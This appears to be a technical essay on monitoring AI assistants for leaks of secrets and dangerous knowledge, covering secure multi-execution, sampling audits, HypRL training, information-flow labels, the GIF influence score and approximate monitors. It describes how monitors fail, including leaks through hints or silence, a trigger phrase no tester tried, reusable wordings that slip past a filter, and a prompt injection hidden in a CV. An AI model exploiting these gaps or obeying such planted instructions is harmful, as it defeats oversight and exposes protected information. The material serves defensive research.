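Secure multi-execution produces runs for a parallel monitor by executing the same system several times with different secrets. For the vault, one copy of the assistant could hold the real code and another a dummy code, such as 12. Sending a reply only when both copies give the same one would still leak information, because silence can reveal the secret just as refusals can. If the actor asks whether the code is below 50, the dummy copy answers yes, so a reply arrives only if the real code is also below 50.

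The developer can avoid this by always sending strangers the reply from the copy with the dummy code and sending the owner the reply from the other copy. The real code then can't affect what strangers see, and no comparison is necessary. This enforces noninterference while the system runs, but it takes about twice as much computation. If the assistant can use tools, the developer must also let only one copy use them, or a supplier might receive the same order twice.

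Sequential monitoring has to remember the past. In the basic algorithm for rules of the form "for all n runs", the monitor stores every session so far and forms every group of n sessions. It tracks how close each group is to a violation and updates the groups that contain the current session whenever that session advances. If the rule concerns groups of three, a million sessions contain

10⁶ × (10⁶ − 1) × (10⁶ − 2) / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷

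triples. A computer that checked a billion triples a second would need more than five years. Each new session would add another 5 × 10¹¹ triples, or about eight minutes of work.

Some rules take far fewer resources to monitor. To check that the same questions always receive the same replies, a monitor can store one reply for each series of questions and compare it with the new reply when the series recurs. To check that an assistant never releases all three shares of a secret, it can keep a list of the shares already released. Finkbeiner describes general methods for such savings, including trees that store the common beginnings of sessions only once. These methods help when somebody has specified which combinations are dangerous.

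Sessions also differ in length. Under the usual definition for finite runs, the comparison stops when the shortest run ends, so when the monitor compares a nine-reply session with a longer one, it misses a leak in the tenth reply.

A more basic problem is that ordinary sessions may not contain the comparison the rule needs. If the assistant's code is 47 all year, the monitor won't find two stored conversations from that year with different codes, however many it reads. Secure multi-execution creates the missing run, but only because someone can give the second copy a different code.

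### What sampling can establish

Auditors can often only send a model questions and record its replies. If they can also set the secret code, they can repeat each question under different codes and estimate how likely each reply is under each code. The table of these probabilities is called the channel.

Sampling is good at finding leaks. Suppose a program learns to guess the code from the assistant's replies, then guesses correctly in 5% of a large number of new conversations, compared with 1% by chance. Apart from sampling error, this shows a min-entropy leakage of at least log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The leakage could be higher, because a better program might guess correctly more often.

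A naive estimate can also show a leak where none exists. Suppose the assistant replies with a random number from 00 to 99 regardless of the code, and the auditor tests each code once. The hundred replies will include about 63 different numbers. If the auditor treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, the estimated leakage is about 6 bits, although the real leakage is zero. With 10,000 replies for each code, a million in all, the same calculation still gives about 0.3 bits. The problem is worse with language models because they can produce so many different texts that most replies occur only once. The auditor has to group similar replies first, which may hide a signal in the wording.

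A sample with no leaks is weak evidence of safety. If 3,000 independent runs contain no leak, the auditor can be about 95% confident that a leak occurs in fewer than one run in a thousand, but only for the questions and conditions tested. A leak that occurs once in a million runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs. The assistant might also reveal the code whenever somebody uses a particular phrase that no tester tried.

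### Training a system on the rule

A developer could use the rule in training instead of checking a finished system against it. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) describes a way to turn a HyperLTL formula into a reward for reinforcement learning.

One example has a firefighter and a medic moving around a grid. The firefighter must put out every fire, and the medic must reach every victim. They have to stay within two cells of each other, and the medic can't enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula requires that for every path the firefighter could take, there is a suitable path for the medic.

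The method first replaces "there is a path" with a function that chooses the medic's path in response to the firefighter's. It then replaces true and false with a number, called robustness, that measures by what margin the paths meet the formula. A requirement that a distance x be less than 3 has the value 3 − x. When two requirements must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their values, and when either is enough, it is the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest. At each step, the robustness of the paths so far is the reward, and a standard learning algorithm tries to maximise it.

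Hsu and colleagues compared this method with shielding, which blocks unsafe actions, on a task where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. The table gives averages after 1,000 training episodes. Every case used the same underlying learning algorithm.

| Map | Collisions, no shield or formula | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
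| ISR | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| Pentagon | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 | 75.2 | 11.9 |
| SUNY | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| MIT | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 23.2 |

HypRL reached the goals in fewer steps on three of the four maps. But on two maps it had no fewer collisions than the agents with neither a shield nor a formula, while the shield prevented all of them. The collision figures are noisy, with a standard error of 0.5 for HypRL on the Pentagon map. We would still expect this difference, because HypRL maximises the probability of obeying the formula, while the shield blocks violations. In this task the shield could use both agents' positions, so it treated a rule about two paths as a safety rule about one combined system, as in Clarkson and Schneider's theorem.

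On the fire problem, HypRL needed 144 steps to rescue the victims on a nine-cell grid, compared with 787 for a standard algorithm with a hand-designed reward. On a 25-cell grid, HypRL took about 8,000 steps, while the standard algorithm failed to rescue them within 10,000. These problems are small, and the method assumes that the agents can observe the entire state. Hsu and colleagues wrote the robustness functions for their experiments by hand.

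The two paths in these tests belong to two agents that act together, whereas a ban on uplift compares what one assistant does in different circumstances. We could adapt the method by training on pairs of conversations with the same questions but different codes, and lowering the reward when the replies differ. This would probably make leaks rarer but wouldn't rule them out. The developer would also still need to measure how much two replies differ, which requires deciding when two texts convey the same thing.

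### Labels on an agent's data

Information-flow control enforces rules about secrets by labelling data. A document might be labelled public or confidential, and its source trusted or untrusted. Anything the system derives from the document inherits its labels. Rules restrict what the system can do with labelled data. For example, confidential data must not influence a public message, and untrusted data must not influence a sensitive action without somebody's approval.

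Suppose an agent working for the vault's owner reads a confidential memo containing the code and then tries to email a stranger. The software around the agent blocks the email because the text might depend on the memo. The software needs only the record of this run, and it blocks the email whether the text contains the code, a hint or a riddle. The labels can also prevent the agent from opening the door, which no limit on leakage does. A stranger's request is labeled untrusted and opening the door is labeled a sensitive action, so the software doesn't let the request trigger it.

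Any word a language model reads may influence any word it writes later. Once the agent has read the memo, a cautious system has to label everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential, so the agent can't even tell a customer when the bank opens. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) call this problem "taint explosion" in *GIF* and propose measuring how strongly each part of the prompt influences each part of the output.

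Their method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, and calculates how much the probabilities of the next word change. If the passage is a malicious instruction that the agent is following, they change a lot. If the passage is irrelevant, they hardly change. The score is an approximation to the Shannon information that the next word gives about the random changes:

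½ × Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the size of the changes, and each λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling a recruitment agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The hidden instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's instructions and 16 for the rest of the text.

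Štorek and colleagues tested whether the scores separate runs that violate a policy from runs that don't. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. GIF averaged 0.87 and cost $15.98, compared with 0.78 and $147.90 when the language model GPT-5.5 judged the influence of each passage.

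GIF did less well on leaks of private information, which are closer to the concern here, than on malicious instructions. When it could use the 50 most influential tokens, its average AUROC was 0.75 on the privacy benchmark and above 0.9 on both benchmarks for malicious instructions. The test also supplied the correct labels for the sensitive text, whereas Štorek and colleagues assign labels by rules of thumb in their working system. They leave better methods to future work.

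The score provably doesn't understate the true flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the changes shrink, and software has verified the proof. But the guarantee applies only to small changes around one prompt. Replacing 47 with 12 in a memo is a large change, and an assistant might barely react to small changes in its representation of "47" yet give a completely different reply to "12". The score is therefore useful for finding suspicious influence, but it can't certify noninterference.

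### Knowledge without a label

Labels follow documents that enter the system while it runs. But the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon may be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. GIF holds those weights fixed and measures only the influence of the prompt.

Suppose the assistant learned the code from a memo in its training data. A stranger asks for the code, and the assistant answers "47". The only input is the stranger's question, which isn't secret, so a system that tracks secrecy labels will treat the answer as public and allow it. The developer could label every output of the model as confidential, but this would block all its answers. Labelling only answers about dangerous subjects requires a filter that recognises them, with the weaknesses that filters have.

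Secure multi-execution has the same difficulty, because a developer can't run a second copy in a world with different chemistry. A model trained without the hazardous material could serve as the second copy, and strangers would receive only its replies. That model might still help them understand a document they already had.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a design in which a filtered model looks up sensitive documents only for trusted users. Labels would be more useful in this design because each document could have one. They would still protect only documents that someone has recognised as sensitive, and not documents that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

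### Enforcing a stricter rule

Someone who favours single-trajectory rules might accept that uplift is a relation between executions and still argue that a monitor should enforce a simpler rule. An approximate rule applied in every conversation may protect people better than an exact rule that nobody can check.

Clarkson and Schneider give a case where such an approximation works well. A limit on the longest response time in each run, which is an ordinary safety property, can replace a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which is a hyperliveness property. Any system that keeps every response under a second also keeps the mean under a second, so the simpler rule never allows a system that the original forbids.

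A similar approximation works for the vault if the code is in a file. The rule is that the assistant never opens the file while talking to anyone except the owner. If the file is the only way the code can reach the assistant, and the assistant keeps no notes from its conversations with the owner, its replies to strangers can't depend on the code. A monitor can enforce this rule by watching a single run. The rule also prevents the assistant from telling a stranger anything harmless from the file, which may be acceptable.

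The rule "the assistant never states the full code" is a different kind of approximation, because an assistant can obey it and still reveal the code through hints. Most rules about dangerous answers from a model's own knowledge are approximations of this kind. They allow some help that the exact rule forbids and forbid some help that it allows, so their value depends on how often they fail.

Even an imperfect rule can be worth having. Suppose a monitor runs in every conversation and stops 90% of leaks, while auditors can apply the exact rule to one conversation in a hundred. Out of 1,000 leaks, the monitor stops 900, and the auditors find about 10 after they have happened. But the 90% figure comes from known leaks, and an actor who finds a wording that gets past the monitor can reuse or share it. The monitor's success rate would then fall until the developer noticed.

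The exact rule helps the developer notice what the monitor has missed, because it defines what counts as a leak. Testers can run the protected assistant twice with the same questions and different codes, and look for replies that differ. For a 2-safety rule, one pair of runs with different replies proves that the approximation has let a leak through, but no practical number of matching pairs can prove that it never will. If the code is in the weights, the testers can't change it and need one of the other comparisons, such as comparing the assistant with a model that never learned the code.
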